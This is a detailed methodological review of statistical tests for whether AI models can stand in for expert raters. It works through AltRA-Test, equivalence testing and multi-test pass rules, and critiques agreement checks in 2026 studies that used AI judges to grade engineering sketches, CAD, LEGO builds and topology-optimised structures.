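The researchers tested GPT-4o mini on 100 films from MovieLens, a collection of viewers' ratings, and on 100 political statements that people had rated for truthfulness. They also replaced people with random labels as a control. The table shows averages over ten runs. The last two rows give the larger of the two TOST p-values, which decides the result.

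| | Films | Political statements |
|---|---|---|
| People in the panel | 19 | 43 |
| Alpha, people only | 0.199 | 0.098 |
| Alpha with the model in one seat | 0.199 | 0.100 |
| Alpha with random labels in one seat | 0.164 | 0.090 |
| Margin (standard deviation between runs) | 0.025 (0.014) | 0.034 (0.030) |
| p-value for the model | 0.004 | 0.155 |
| p-value for random labels | 0.505 | 0.092 |

The paper concludes that the model can pass for a human rater of films but not of political statements. The result for films is plausible, since the model left alpha unchanged and random labels lowered it by more than the margin. The failure on political statements is hard to interpret, because the model changed alpha by only 0.002, far less than the average margin, and random labels came closer to passing than the model did. This is probably because the margin was unstable. Its standard deviation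 is nearly as large as its average, so in some runs it must have been close to zero, making the test almost impossible to pass. The panel was also so large that even random labels in one seat hardly changed its alpha.

Researchers may also be able to lower the p-values by drawing more bootstrap samples, without collecting any new ratings. The t statistic divides by a standard error that shrinks as the sample size grows, and the paper's notation suggests that this sample size is the number of bootstrap samples. If the two average alphas are identical, the bootstrap alphas have a standard deviation of 0.05, and the margin is 0.025, then t would be 2.5 with 50 bootstrap samples and 7.9 with 500. For the films, the reported p-values did tend to fall as the number of samples rose from 50 to 500. For the political statements they followed no clear pattern, possibly because more samples raise the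 p-value in any run where the observed difference is larger than the margin. Either way, the p-value of 0.004 is not a reliable measure of the evidence. It would be sounder to use the spread of the bootstrap differences, which doesn't shrink with more samples.

The recommended minimum of 80 items also seems too low. It comes from a formula that requires a value from the normal distribution, such as 1.645, but the paper uses the confidence level, 0.95, instead. With 1.645, the minimum would be nearly 240.

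### AltRA-Test

AltRA-Test, by Omar and colleagues, also compares the alpha of a human panel with that of a mixed one, but it is a non-inferiority test, so a judge that raises agreement passes. It ignores who gave which rating, which means that different experts can rate different designs. Each round of the test works as follows:

1. Draw a bootstrap sample of the designs.
2. For each design in it, draw three of its human ratings.
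3. Replace one of the three, chosen at random, with the judge's rating.
4. Compute alpha for the human ratings and for the mixed ratings.
5. Subtract the human alpha from the mixed alpha and add the margin.

The margin is 10% of human disagreement, or 0.1 × (1 − human alpha). Larger panels get a smaller margin, because one member has less influence on them. After several hundred rounds, the judge passes if the lower 5% quantile of the results, the value that 95% of them exceed, is above zero.

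Suppose human agreement is 0.40 and agreement in the mixed panel is 0.37. The allowed loss is 0.1 × 0.60, or 0.06, and the actual loss is 0.03, so the average result is +0.03. A positive average isn't enough to pass, because another set of designs might have given a larger loss. If the results from 100 designs have a standard deviation of 0.025, the lower 5% quantile is 0.03 − 1.645 × 0.025, or −0.011, and the judge fails. In about 12% of the rounds, the loss exceeds the allowed 0.06. With 300 designs, the standard deviation would be about 0.014, the quantile would rise to +0.006, and the same judge would pass.

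The constant rater does much worse here than in the alternative annotator test. If three experts' scores have an alpha of r, replacing one expert with a constant rater cuts it to about r/2. For creativity, alpha would fall from 0.24 to 0.12, a loss well above the margin of 0.076. A constant rater could pass only if the experts' alpha were below about 0.17.

The 10% margin is a percentage of the experts' disagreement, so it is less strict when they agree less. For usefulness, where the experts' alpha is 0.60, the panel's alpha can fall by 0.04, or 7%, and stay within the margin. For creativity, where the experts agree little, it can fall by 0.076, or nearly a third.

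### How well AltRA-Test works

Omar and colleagues first tried the test on simulated ratings, where they knew whether the judge was more or less accurate than the humans. More accurate judges passed 88% of the time with 100 items, 94% with 150 and 98% with 200. Less accurate judges passed less than 5% of the time on average at every size. In the same simulations, AltRA-Test accepted more good judges than the other two procedures at the same rate of false passes, and its advantage was largest with few items. The test's developers made this comparison and chose the simulated conditions.

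They then applied it to 18 models and 20 sets of human ratings of text, images, audio and video. With a standard prompt that told the model to reason first, 71 of the 201 pairs of judge and dataset (35%) passed. In 49 of those 71, the mixed panel agreed better than the human one. Choosing the best of up to five prompting techniques for each pair raised the number of passes to 95 (47%). The second figure is somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the prompt using the same data they tested it on.

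The choice of prompt made little difference overall. A majority vote over three prompts passed in 41% of pairs, a plain prompt in 37%, and a prompt with five rated examples in 35%. Adding more than five examples rarely changed a result. The dataset mattered much more. Every judge passed at guessing the star rating of a restaurant review, and none passed at rating how persuasive an argument was or how well a caption described a photograph.

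About 100 items were usually enough. Judges that passed with 300 items needed 115 on average. This average excludes judges that failed with 300, so it doesn't show how many items a borderline judge needs.

Only one dataset, of small images of everyday objects, had known correct answers for checking the test. On that dataset, eight of the nine judges that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate judges did. On nine datasets that suited both procedures, AltRA-Test and the alternative annotator test gave the same verdict in 68 of 94 cases. Because the two tests can disagree, researchers should choose one before they see the results.

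None of the 20 datasets contains ratings of engineering designs. The closest are preferences between landing pages and between generated images, and human agreement on both was 0.12. Omar and colleagues advise against relying on the test when human agreement is below 0.2, because a judge that has learned nothing can then pass. In their simulations, a judge that answered at random never passed when human agreement was between 0.1 and 0.2, but passed in 62 to 92% of runs when agreement was below 0.05. Five of the 20 datasets, with 39 of the 201 pairs, fall below 0.2, so passes on those datasets mean little.

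### When the judge is more consistent than the experts

A judge can fail an equivalence test on alpha, as on average error, by being too good. The ideal judge from the earlier calculation of the reliability ceiling gives a score that is exactly the part the experts' scores share. Replacing one expert in a panel of three with this judge raises alpha from r to 3r/(2 + r). For usefulness, alpha rises from 0.60 to 0.69, a gain more than twice AltRA-Test's margin of 0.04. The ideal judge therefore passes the non-inferiority test but would fail an equivalence test with the same margin.

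Omar and colleagues confirmed this with an equivalence version of AltRA-Test. At the standard margin, the pass rate for judges more accurate than the humans fell from 98% to 3%. The equivalence version also needs far more data. With a slightly wider margin, judges exactly as accurate as the humans passed 7% of the time with 100 items and 52% with 300.

Non-inferiority is therefore the better standard for a panel that selects designs. But if the ideal judge joined a usefulness panel, a paper could truthfully report an alpha of 0.69, and readers would conclude that the experts agree more than they do. Researchers should report the alpha of the human ratings alone next to that of the mixed panel. They should do the same when a judge fails an equivalence test, because the failure doesn't show whether the judge is worse or better than the experts.

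### Which design ratings qualify

| | Alternative annotator test | Statistical Turing Test | AltRA-Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters per design | At least 3 | At least 4, in two groups | At least 3 |
| Recommended number of designs | 50 to 100 | At least 80 | At least 100 |
| Can different people rate different designs? | Only if each rates enough of them | Only if each rates enough of them | Yes |
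| Milk frothers, two experts | No | No | No |
| Phone holders, three experts | Yes | No | Yes |

Each milk-frother sketch has only two expert ratings, so none of the three tests can show whether a judge could join an expert panel rating them. The alternative annotator test can run with two raters, but it leaves one out, so only one remains for comparison. The test then only checks whether the judge matches Expert 2 as well as Expert 1 does, which is the same comparison as the expert baseline.

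Adding the three trained novices would make a panel of five and satisfy the rule, but would change what the test measures, because their creativity ratings have so little in common with the experts'. In the simulations by Omar and colleagues, when raters fell into two groups with different views, a judge that followed the larger group usually passed and one that followed a much smaller group rarely did. With three novices and two experts, a judge that rates like the novices would be more likely to pass than one that rates like the experts. There is a similar effect in real ratings of the safety of chatbot conversations, where four models passed with the whole pool of 123 raters, but only one passed in each of 13 demographic groups.

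The novices are more useful in a variant of the alternative annotator test for cases with a single trusted expert. This variant checks whether the judge's scores or a non-expert's are closer to the expert's. Researchers could run it on the milk frothers once for each expert, comparing the judge with the three novices. A pass would justify using the judge in place of a trained novice, but not an expert.

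The phone holder sketches can be used for two of the tests. The three experts' pairwise agreement on uniqueness averages 0.48, well above the minimum of 0.2. The sketches are already published, so a researcher only has to run the judge on them.

The experts' agreement on creativity, 0.24, barely meets the requirement. With about 875 sketches, its 95% interval runs from about 0.18 to 0.30, so the true value could be below 0.2. With only 100 sketches, the interval would run from about 0.05 to 0.42, and researchers couldn't tell whether the test was meaningful.

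At the speed and wage that Edwards and colleagues assume, an expert could provide the missing third rating for 100 sketches in 25 minutes for $83. AltRA-Test allows several experts to share the work. For creativity, it would be wise to collect more than 100 ratings, since Omar and colleagues found that more ratings are needed before results stabilize when human agreement is low.

Passing any of these tests qualifies a judge for only one seat. Putting the same judge in two seats inflates alpha, because the judge agrees perfectly with its own copy. If the same random scores filled two of three seats, the panel's alpha would be about 0.33, higher than the 0.24 that real experts reach on creativity.

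## Reading the combined result: the sketch-rating study

Edwards and colleagues applied nine tests to every combination of judge, criterion and reference expert, and counted how many each judge passed in each of three runs. The counts are high for uniqueness and drawing quality and low for usefulness, and they often differ greatly depending on which of the two experts is the reference. They also depend on a pass rule that is nearly impossible to meet in some cases and nearly impossible to fail in others.

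### The pass rule

Seven of the nine tests compare the judge with the expert baseline. The judge passes if its result is at least 0.8 times the experts' where higher is better, or at most 1.2 times theirs where lower is better. The eighth, the equivalence test, uses a fixed margin of one point. The ninth, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, is a difference test that checks whether one rater's scores tend to be higher than the other's on the same designs. The judge passes this test if the p-value, after correction for multiple comparisons, is above 0.05.

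Edwards and colleagues chose 20% partly to allow for sampling variation. They also note that most judges agree with an expert less closely than the experts agree with each other, so a cutoff exactly at the baseline would fail nearly all judges and hide the differences between them. The table shows what a judge needs to pass on each milk-frother criterion, calculated from the baselines in the 2025 conference version.

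| | Usefulness | Uniqueness | Drawing quality | Creativity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted kappa, at least | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Rank correlation, at least | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Top-set overlap, at least | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Mean absolute error, at most | 1.20 | 1.32 | 1.39 | 1.50 |
| Mean difference, at most | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| Limits of agreement, at most ± | 3.13 | 3.42 | 3.18 | 3.76 |

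The intraclass correlation, the seventh of these tests, has practically the same bar as kappa.

### Results by criterion

The next table gives the journal version's figures for the average number of tests passed over three runs. The other people are the three trained novices for the milk frothers and the third expert for the phone holders.

| | Best judge, Expert 1 | Best judge, Expert 2 | Other people, Expert 1 | Other people, Expert 2 |
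|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk frothers: uniqueness | 7.67 (o3) | 8.67 (text, o1) | 5 to 9 | 3 to 9 |
| Milk frothers: drawing quality | 8 (o1) | 8.67 (o3) | 2 to 5 | 8 |
| Milk frothers: creativity | 4 (three judges) | 7 (o3) | 3 to 4 | 4 to 5 |
| Milk frothers: usefulness | 3.67 (o3) | 1.67 (three judges) | 1 to 3.33 | 1 to 2 |
| Phone holders: uniqueness | 7.33 (text and image) | 8.67 (text) | 7.67 | 9 |
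| Phone holders: technical goodness | 5 (o3) | 7.33 (o3) | 9 | 9 |

Edwards and colleagues conclude that reasoning models make the best judges. The results for milk frother uniqueness support this: o1 averaged 7.33 and 8.67 against the two experts, while GPT-4o with the same inputs averaged 5.33 and 4.33. But o1 was the worst of the five judges on technical goodness, with averages of 2 and 2.67, so choosing a reasoning model doesn't guarantee a good result on a new criterion.

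The judge without examples did poorly on uniqueness and creativity but passed averages of 7.33 and 8 tests on drawing quality. Edwards and colleagues suggest that the model had already learned to assess visual quality during training and needed only the image. If that holds for other sketches, researchers could use the judge to rate drawing quality without example scores, though they would still need expert ratings to check it.

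The detailed results are weaker than the abstract's claim that the reasoning judges "consistently outperform" two of the three novices on all criteria. For usefulness against Expert 2, the best judge beat only one novice. In the other comparisons, the claim often counts ties as outperforming. It also relies on choosing the best judge separately for each criterion and expert. Taken individually, o3 and o1 each matched or beat at least two novices in five of the eight comparisons.

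### When the reference expert changes

On the uniqueness of phone holders, the o3 judge passed an average of 3.33 tests against Expert 1 and 8.33 against Expert 2, with the judge's scores the same in both comparisons. In the first run, it passed two tests against Expert 1 and eight against Expert 2.

Most of that gap comes from Expert 1's average being 0.81 points above Expert 2's, while the judge's average was below both. (The paper's text describes Expert 1 as the more conservative rater, but the signs in its tables imply that Expert 1 was unusually generous.) If Expert 1 had scored every design 0.81 points lower, the judge would have passed about seven tests at the published thresholds. It would still have failed the difference test and, narrowly, the rank correlation test.

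The judge also could not learn that Expert 1 was generous, because its examples were all designs on which the two experts agreed. To imitate one expert, a laboratory should draw the examples only from that expert's scores, or estimate the offset on a separate set of designs and subtract it.

For drawing quality, the choice of expert changes which judge looks best. Against Expert 1, the o3 judge averaged 4.33 tests and o1 averaged 8. Against Expert 2, o3 averaged 8.67 and o1 averaged 7.33. Edwards and colleagues suggest that a judge may find it harder to imitate an expert who diverges from other experts. This is consistent with the phone holder results, where Experts 2 and 3 agreed well with each other and less well with Expert 1.

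The choice of baseline pair matters as much. The next table reassesses the first run for phone-holder uniqueness against Expert 2, using the same scores but taking the bars from Experts 2 and 3 instead of Experts 1 and 2.

| Judge | Published baseline (Experts 1 and 2) | Baseline of Experts 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 7 | 3 or 4 |
| Text | 9 | 5 |
| Text and image | 8 | 3 |
| o1 | 8 | 2 |
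| o3 | 8 | 7 |

With the published baseline, all five judges look close to expert level and the text judge is the best. With the other pair, only o3 does well. (The result for the judge without examples depends on how its error was rounded.)

### Why usefulness came out worst

The two experts agreed more on usefulness than on any other milk-frother criterion, but the AI judges and the novices all did worst on it. Edwards and colleagues suggest that experts judge usefulness by specialised rules of thumb that a few examples can't convey. They acknowledge that the higher standard set by the experts' closer agreement could also explain the result.

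The limit on the mean difference depends heavily on how closely the experts' averages agree. Their average usefulness scores differ by only 0.01 points, so a judge's average must be within 0.012 points of an expert's to pass. With about 875 designs, the mean difference has a standard error of roughly 0.05, so even an unbiased judge would pass only about one time in five. On drawing quality, the experts' averages are 0.67 points apart, so a judge can be biased by 0.8 points and still pass.

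Scoring the same ratings against both sets of bars separates the two effects. This table shows the results for the o1 judge's first run in the conference version. Each cell gives the tests passed against Expert 1 and Expert 2.

| | Creativity ratings | Usefulness ratings |
|---|---|---|
| With the bars for creativity | 5 and 7 | 7 and 4 |
| With the bars for usefulness | 3 and 4 | 3 and 2 |

When each criterion is judged by its own bars, the total is 12 for creativity and 5 for usefulness. When both are judged by the same bars, the totals are 12 and 11 with the creativity bars, or 7 and 5 with the usefulness bars. Most of the gap between the two criteria therefore comes from the difference in bars.

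That doesn't mean the judge understands usefulness as well as creativity. The experts have more in common on usefulness, so there is more for a judge to capture. The model behind the reliability ceiling gives an estimate of how much it did capture. If the judge correlates at c with the part that the experts share, and the experts' ceilings are a₁ and a₂, then

r₁ = c × a₁ and r₂ = c × a₂

where r₁ and r₂ are the judge's correlations with the two experts. The correlation between the experts, r₁₂, is a₁ × a₂. Multiplying the first two equations and solving for c gives

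c = √(r₁ × r₂ / r₁₂)

For the o1 judge, the average over the three conference runs is 0.74 for uniqueness, 0.54 for drawing quality, 0.47 for creativity and 0.36 for usefulness. Usefulness is the lowest in every run. These figures are approximate because the model assumes that anything the judge shares with one expert, the other expert shares too. This assumption is doubtful for usefulness, where the judge's rank correlation was 0.42 with Expert 1 and 0.22 with Expert 2.

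Both explanations are partly right. The high bar explains most of the low count, but the judge also missed more of what the experts agreed on. A lack of engineering knowledge is a plausible reason. The trained novices, who were psychology students, had the same difficulty, and the judges were also weaker on technical goodness, which requires knowledge of 3D printing. However, the experts showed no significant differences in their technical-goodness ratings, so a high bar may also contribute to that weakness.

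If the problem is missing knowledge, supplying it should help. In *Predictive Prototyping*, Yong (2026) gave GPT-4o retrieved reference material and asked it to predict the cost, performance and usability of designs from sketches. Its predictions of cost and performance were more accurate than those of individual people or a crowd. This is encouraging, but a model could predict performance well and still disagree with experts about usefulness. A direct test would add the same kind of material to the usefulness prompt and check whether the judge's correlation with both experts rises.

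### Narrow passes and free passes

The pass rule compares point estimates and ignores their uncertainty, so a tiny change can alter the number of tests passed. Trained Novice 3 passed seven creativity tests against Expert 2 in the conference version and five in the journal version, although both versions took the novice's ratings from the same earlier research. The novice's kappa was 0.23 against a threshold of 0.21 in the conference version, and 0.19 against a threshold of 0.192 in the journal version. The novice lost two passes because kappa fell short by less than a hundredth and the intraclass correlation also fell below its threshold.

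A sounder rule would test whether the judge's result is reliably above the bar. On each bootstrap sample, the researcher subtracts 0.8 times the experts' result from the judge's, and the judge passes if the whole 90% interval for this difference is above zero. For the o3 judge's creativity scores against Expert 2, a rough calculation gives an interval of 0.02 to 0.16 for the difference in rank correlation, so the judge passes. The interval for kappa is −0.02 to 0.12, so the published pass on that measure could be due to chance.

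The nine tests also measure far fewer than nine things:

- Kappa and the intraclass correlation are nearly the same number.
- The mean difference, the equivalence test and the difference test all compare the general level of the scores.
- The mean absolute error and the limits of agreement both depend on the spread of the differences.
- Rank correlation and top-set overlap both concern the order of the designs, although ties and chance strongly affect the second.

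Some of these tests are very easy to pass. In the first creativity run, the five AI judges and three novices passed 68 tests in total against the two experts, and 58 of those passes came from four tests: mean absolute error, limits of agreement, equivalence and top-set overlap. A rater who gave every sketch the same score would probably pass all four. No judge or novice passed the mean-difference test or the difference test, and only the o3 judge, against Expert 2, passed on kappa and the intraclass correlation.

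The text judge is a useful check because it never saw the drawings. It still passed eight of the nine tests on drawing quality in one run against Expert 2 and in another against Expert 1. Its first run wasn't pure chance, since its rank correlation with Expert 2 was 0.28, perhaps because students who draw carefully also write fuller notes. But in the second conference run that correlation fell to 0.10, and the judge still passed six tests. A judge could therefore pass six tests with almost no ability to tell a good drawing from a bad one.

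The difference test has the opposite problem. It gets harder to pass as the number of designs grows, and the experts fail it against each other on uniqueness, creativity and drawing quality. In one conference run, the o1 judge failed on uniqueness even though its average was 0.16 points from Expert 1's, half the gap between the experts. The correction for multiple comparisons raises the p-values to prevent false claims of a difference, but because a high p-value counts as a pass here, it also makes the test easier to pass. On phone-holder uniqueness, o1 passed against Expert 1 with a corrected p-value of 0.054, which can't have been higher than 0.027 before the correction.

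### When every test has to pass

Whether several tests need a correction depends on how the claim combines them. Suppose a researcher will call a judge fit for use only if it passes a test of rank correlation, a test of kappa and an equivalence test, each at the 5% level. No correction is needed, for the same reason that the two halves of TOST need none. An unfit judge is below the required standard on at least one of the three measures and has at most a 5% chance of passing that test, so its chance of passing all three is also at most 5%.

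Requiring a judge to pass every test makes good judges fail more often. A judge with a 90% chance of passing each of nine independent tests would pass all nine only 39% of the time. Overlap between the tests reduces this problem, but it is still a reason to require only a few tests that matter for the intended use and report the other results descriptively.

Tests need a correction when passing any one of them would be enough to support the claim. Comparing five judges with two experts gives ten chances to pass. If all the judges were unfit and the ten tests were independent, at least one test would be passed by luck 40% of the time. The Bonferroni correction reduces this risk by running each test at the 0.5% level instead of 5%. A researcher who tries several criteria and reports the one that worked needs the same kind of correction.

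A rule such as "at least seven of nine" falls between the two, and neither argument covers it. Seven of the study's nine tests compare a result with a threshold and have no p-value, so the rule's false-pass rate is unknown. Researchers can estimate it by shuffling a judge's scores among the designs many times and recording how often the shuffled scores pass at least seven tests.

Edwards and colleagues make a good case for using several measures. In their example, Trained Novice 3's drawing-quality scores were close to Expert 1's on average but ranked the designs differently. The choice of measure also changes which criterion looks best. The o3 judge beat the expert baseline for error and rank correlation on creativity and drawing quality but not on uniqueness, yet the best judges passed more tests on uniqueness than on creativity. These examples are a reason to report the measures side by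 side. Adding up the passes hides which tests a judge passed, because five easy passes give the same total as five that include kappa and rank correlation.

### What "expert-equivalent" covers

Edwards and colleagues also state a stricter standard, under which a judge can be treated as reliable as a human rater on a criterion if it consistently shows close agreement, low error, low bias, equivalence, no significant difference and strong correlation. No AI judge in the journal version meets this standard. Of 90 combinations of judge, criterion and run, none passed all nine tests against Expert 1, and 11 passed all nine against Expert 2.

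That standard is too strict in one respect, because the experts themselves usually fail the difference test. A fairer standard requires at least eight passes against both experts in the same run.

| | Judges with at least eight passes against both experts |
|---|---|
| Milk frothers: uniqueness | o1, in two of three runs |
| Milk frothers: drawing quality | o1 and the judge without examples, each in two of three runs |
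| Phone holders: uniqueness | Text and image, in one of three runs |
| Creativity, usefulness, technical goodness | None |

The study therefore supports only a narrow claim about two particular experts and these milk frothers. For uniqueness and, by a less strict standard, drawing quality, the o1 judge usually agreed with each expert about as well as the experts agreed with each other. For creativity, the o3 judge came close to this level of agreement with Expert 2 but not with Expert 1. No judge came close with either expert for usefulness.

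The paper's claims vary in strength. The published abstract states that the judges "approach expert-equivalent performance" on uniqueness, creativity and drawing quality, which is fair for uniqueness and drawing quality but generous for creativity. The list of contributions goes further, describing a judge that "achieves expert-equivalent performance". Whether that is accurate depends on the criterion, the expert and the measure. Matching scores also don't show how the judge arrived at them. *Exploring Human and Language Model Alignment in Perceived Design Similarity* points out that ratings within the range of human variation can conceal the reasoning and biases behind them.

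### From the 2025 version to newer models

The April 2025 preprint tested four AI judges on only the milk frother dataset. Its abstract stated that the o1 judge "achieves expert-level agreement" on uniqueness and drawing quality. The journal version added the o3 judge and the phone holder dataset, and softened the abstract. The phone holder dataset was valuable mainly because it exposed weaknesses. The o1 judge, which had been the best in the preprint, did badly on technical goodness, and the third expert's ratings showed how much the baseline depends on which experts it includes.

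Many counts also changed between the versions, even for judges that appear in both. The text-and-image judge's average for uniqueness against Expert 2 fell from 7.33 to 4.33. The conference version also has some errors. It gives the text judge an average of 8.67 for runs of 9, 4 and 8, which average 7. Its usefulness counts are about one test too high. For example, it lists four passes for the judge without examples in the first run against Expert 1, but only three of the published results meet the stated rule. Researchers who cite the counts should take them from the journal version.

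No replication with models newer than o3 seems to have appeared by early December 2026, although GPT-4o, o1 and o3 are now several generations old. Newer models may well do better, particularly on usefulness. Both datasets are public, so a replication would need only new model ratings.

The nearest recent work, *How LLMs See Creativity* (2026), is from outside engineering. It tested models on hand-drawn sketches and AI-generated images without giving them rated examples, and concludes that they can match human judgments of visual creativity. When a model misidentified the object in a sketch, its agreement with people dropped only modestly, and agreement was highest for drawings that the human raters also couldn't clearly categorise. Such mistakes may matter more in engineering, because a rater who mistakes a milk frother's pump for its handle can hardly assess whether the device would work.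 The study lists design among the domains that still need testing.

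## Where agreement fails when models grade CAD, structures and diagrams

Engineering benchmarks now use AI judges to grade other models' designs and answers, usually after a small check against human ratings. The quality of these checks varies so much that a correlation of 0.975 from one is less informative than a kappa of 0.12 from another.

Five studies from 2026 gave AI judges different tasks. *Do VLMs Reason Like Engineers?* (Wasiq, Tawseeq and colleagues, 2026) used a judge to mark worked solutions to problems in subjects such as fluid mechanics. *Enginuity* (Kumar, Motiyani and colleagues, 2026) used two judges to grade answers to questions about engineering diagrams. *BrickBench* (Kulits, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested a judge that chose the better designed of two LEGO assemblies, and *TO-Agents* used one to score structures by how tree-like their branching is. *Reward misalignment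 as an opportunity for materials discovery* (Okabe, Kishida and colleagues, 2026) used a model to judge which of two crystals has the flatter electronic band, a pattern that physicists read off a plot.

| | Human raters | Saw the judge's scores first? | Sample | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasiq and colleagues | 9 engineering students | Yes | 393 scores from 36 reviews | Correlation 0.975 |
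| Kumar and colleagues | 1 domain expert | No | 15 answers | Weighted kappa 0.40, correlation 0.67 |
| Kulits and colleagues | 102 crowd workers | No | 4,080 judgments | Same order for 34 of 36 pairs of generators |
| *TO-Agents* | 4 reviewers, not described as experts | No | 100 designs | Kappa 0.12 to 0.16 for one set, −0.11 to 0.02 for the other |
| Okabe and colleagues | 10 researchers in the field | No | 172 of 200 comparisons | 80% |

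The last study used existing crystals instead of model-generated designs, but it is the only one of the five with a panel of specialists.

### When raters see the judge's score first

Wasiq and colleagues built a judge that divides a solution into eight stages, such as reading the diagram, choosing equations and doing the algebra. Each stage starts at 10 points and loses 2, 4, 7 or 10 for every error. Nine students then reviewed four solutions each. They first marked every stage right or wrong without seeing the judge's score. They then saw the score and the reasons for it, and rated the score on a five-point scale from "much too low" through "about right" to "much too high".

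The researchers converted these responses into human scores by adding between −2 and 2 points to the judge's score. The human score is therefore the judge's own score with a small adjustment, so the two are almost certain to correlate. If σ is the standard deviation of the judge's scores, v is the variance of the adjustments, and the two are unrelated, the correlation is

r = σ / √(σ² + v)

The published figures imply that σ is roughly 4 points. If students picked one of the five responses at random, v would be 2 and the correlation would be 4/√18, or about 0.94. If they called every score much too high, the correlation would be close to 1, because subtracting the same amount from every score hardly changes the correlation.

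The average gap of 0.67 points is slightly more informative, since random responses would give a gap of about 1.2. But the gap can't exceed 2 points either, and seeing a score first probably pulls people's judgments towards it. The students chose "about right" for 49% of the scores.

This method also can't show whether the judge's scores are at the right level. The main judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash's solutions an average of 8.0 out of 10 when it scored all the stages in one pass and 2.9 when it used the full procedure. A second judge, Qwen3-VL-32B, gave them averages of 8.9 and 0.9. Students could change a score by at most two points, so they couldn't indicate that a 2.9 should have been an 8.0.

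The students' blind right-or-wrong marks would make a much better test, but the 0.975 figure doesn't include them. Researchers could check how often the judge deducted points from stages the students had marked right, and how often it gave full points to stages they had marked wrong.

### What 15 answers can establish

The domain expert in the diagram study graded 15 answers, three for each of the judges' scores from 1 to 5. Kumar and colleagues take the resulting correlation of 0.67 as support for their judges. Its 95% confidence interval shows how little 15 answers can establish:

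1. Converting the correlation gives z = ½ ln(1.67/0.33), or 0.811.
2. The margin of error is 1.96/√(15 − 3), or 0.566.
3. The interval for z is therefore 0.245 to 1.377.
4. Converting both ends back gives correlations of 0.24 and 0.88.

The judges' scores would explain 6% of the variation in the expert's scores at the lower end of the interval and 77% at the upper end, so the data are compatible with judges that are anywhere from nearly useless to very good. About 120 answers would narrow the interval for the correlation to between 0.56 and 0.76.

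Choosing equal numbers of good and bad answers probably did not inflate the correlation here. It can do so by making the sample more varied than the full set, but the confidence intervals for the average scores imply that the judges' scores were spread at least as widely in the full set. A more serious gap is the lack of a second expert, which means the kappa of 0.40 cannot be compared with agreement between experts.

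The check also doesn't test whether a judge can read a diagram. The judges received a blank image with the question, the correct answer, an explanation of why it is correct and the answer to be graded, so they only had to compare texts. A judge without a reference answer would have to read the diagram itself, and the same study suggests it would do less well. Four models asked to list the numbered parts in a diagram found 79 to 84% of them in the common assembly views but only 62% in wiring diagrams.

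A large number of scores can also come from a small sample. The 393 scores in the worked-problem study come from 36 reviews by nine students, and scores from the same review are unlikely to be independent. In *TO-Agents*, each set has 200 pairs of scores but only 50 designs.

### Ranking generators is easier than grading designs

Kulits and colleagues had the largest sample. They showed each of 102 crowd workers 40 pairs of LEGO assemblies, with four views of each assembly. Different AI agents had built the two assemblies in each pair from the same prompt, and the workers chose the better designed one. The AI judge had also answered this question. The researchers converted both sets of choices into ratings for nine agents, and the two resulting rankings agreed on the order of 34 of the 36 pairs of agents.

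This is good evidence that the judge can rank agents by how much ordinary people like their designs, but much weaker evidence that it can tell which of two particular designs is better. Suppose people and the judge each prefer agent A's assembly to agent B's in 60% of comparisons, but the judge's choices are unrelated to which assemblies people liked. The judge and a person would agree on 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52% of comparisons, which is barely better than a coin toss. Yet with about 113 judgments per pair of agents, the study's average, the majority of people's choices and the majority of the judge's would each favor A about 98% of the time.

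A researcher comparing generators can rely on the agreement between rankings. Someone picking the best of ten designs for one product needs to know how often the judge agrees with a person on single comparisons, and how often two people agree with each other.

Crowd workers are reasonable raters for the appeal of a toy, but they aren't design experts. In a separate study, five people familiar with LEGO design tried to pick out the human design in 360 pairs and succeeded 323 times. Each pair had one assembly by a person and one by an agent or a specialised model. The two assemblies showed different subjects, so the raters may have used clues other than quality. The pairs would be a useful test for an AI judge, because it is known which assembly a person designed.

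### Phone stands and cantilevers

Topology optimisation computes where to put material within a given space, usually to make a structure as stiff as possible. In *TO-Agents*, AI agents repeatedly changed the solver's settings to make structures look more like a branching tree. A judge based on Google's Gemma 3 27B scored each result from 1 to 5. The agents produced ten sequences of phone stands and ten of cantilever beams (beams fixed at one end), each with an original design and four revisions. Four people scored all the designs using the same instructions as the judge.

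| | Phone stands, two people | Phone stands, judge and person | Cantilevers, two people | Cantilevers, judge and person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same score | 40–66% | 30–32% | 40–46% | 10–25% |
| Within one point | 84–96% | 66–76% | 80–98% | 58–75% |
| Kappa | 0.24 to 0.58 | 0.12 to 0.16 | 0.22 to 0.32 | −0.11 to 0.02 |

The kappas appear to be unweighted, which counts a near miss as a full disagreement, so they aren't comparable with the weighted values in the sketch-rating study. For phone stands, the judge and a person gave the same score 32% of the time, above the chance rate of about 21% calculated from the kappa. For cantilevers, they did so 20% of the time, below the calculated chance rate of about 25%.

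This failure does not show in the averages. The judge gave the cantilevers an average of 3.00 and the people gave them 2.97, so the judge would pass an equivalence test at any ordinary margin.

One reason for the contrast is that the judge gave 89% of its scores between 2 and 4, while people used the whole scale more freely. The most common mismatch for cantilevers was a 2 from a person and a 3 from the judge, in 31 of the 200 pairs. A judge that always answered 3 would also have had an average close to the people's and been within one point of every human score from 2 to 4. The 68% of cantilever scores that fell within one point of the human score are therefore weak evidence of skill.

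Over the revisions, the judge's average score for phone stands rose from 2.5 to 3.5, and people's scores also rose. For cantilevers, people's scores rose while the judge's stayed near 3. *TO-Agents* suggests that branching is harder to assess in these beams, even for people, and the lower agreement between people supports this. But people still agreed with one another on the cantilevers well above chance, so the designs contained differences that the judge missed.

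The contrast could be smaller than it looks. If each design counts as one observation, the 95% interval for the overall phone-stand kappa of 0.14 is roughly −0.03 to 0.30. If all 200 pairs count separately, it is 0.06 to 0.22. The correct interval lies between these two, because four people's scores for one design are related but not identical.

The paper suggests that the judge might serve as a fifth rater for phone stands, but its results are evidence against this. The judge's highest kappa with any person is below the lowest kappa between two people, and the same is true of the other two measures. A replacement test would be a better way to decide, but 50 phone stands are half the minimum that Omar and colleagues recommend.

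The judge's errors also affected the designs, because the agents were told to base each revision on the highest-scoring design so far. In one phone-stand sequence, the judge gave its highest score to a structure that the human designer rejected as disordered.

### Measuring a model against ten experts

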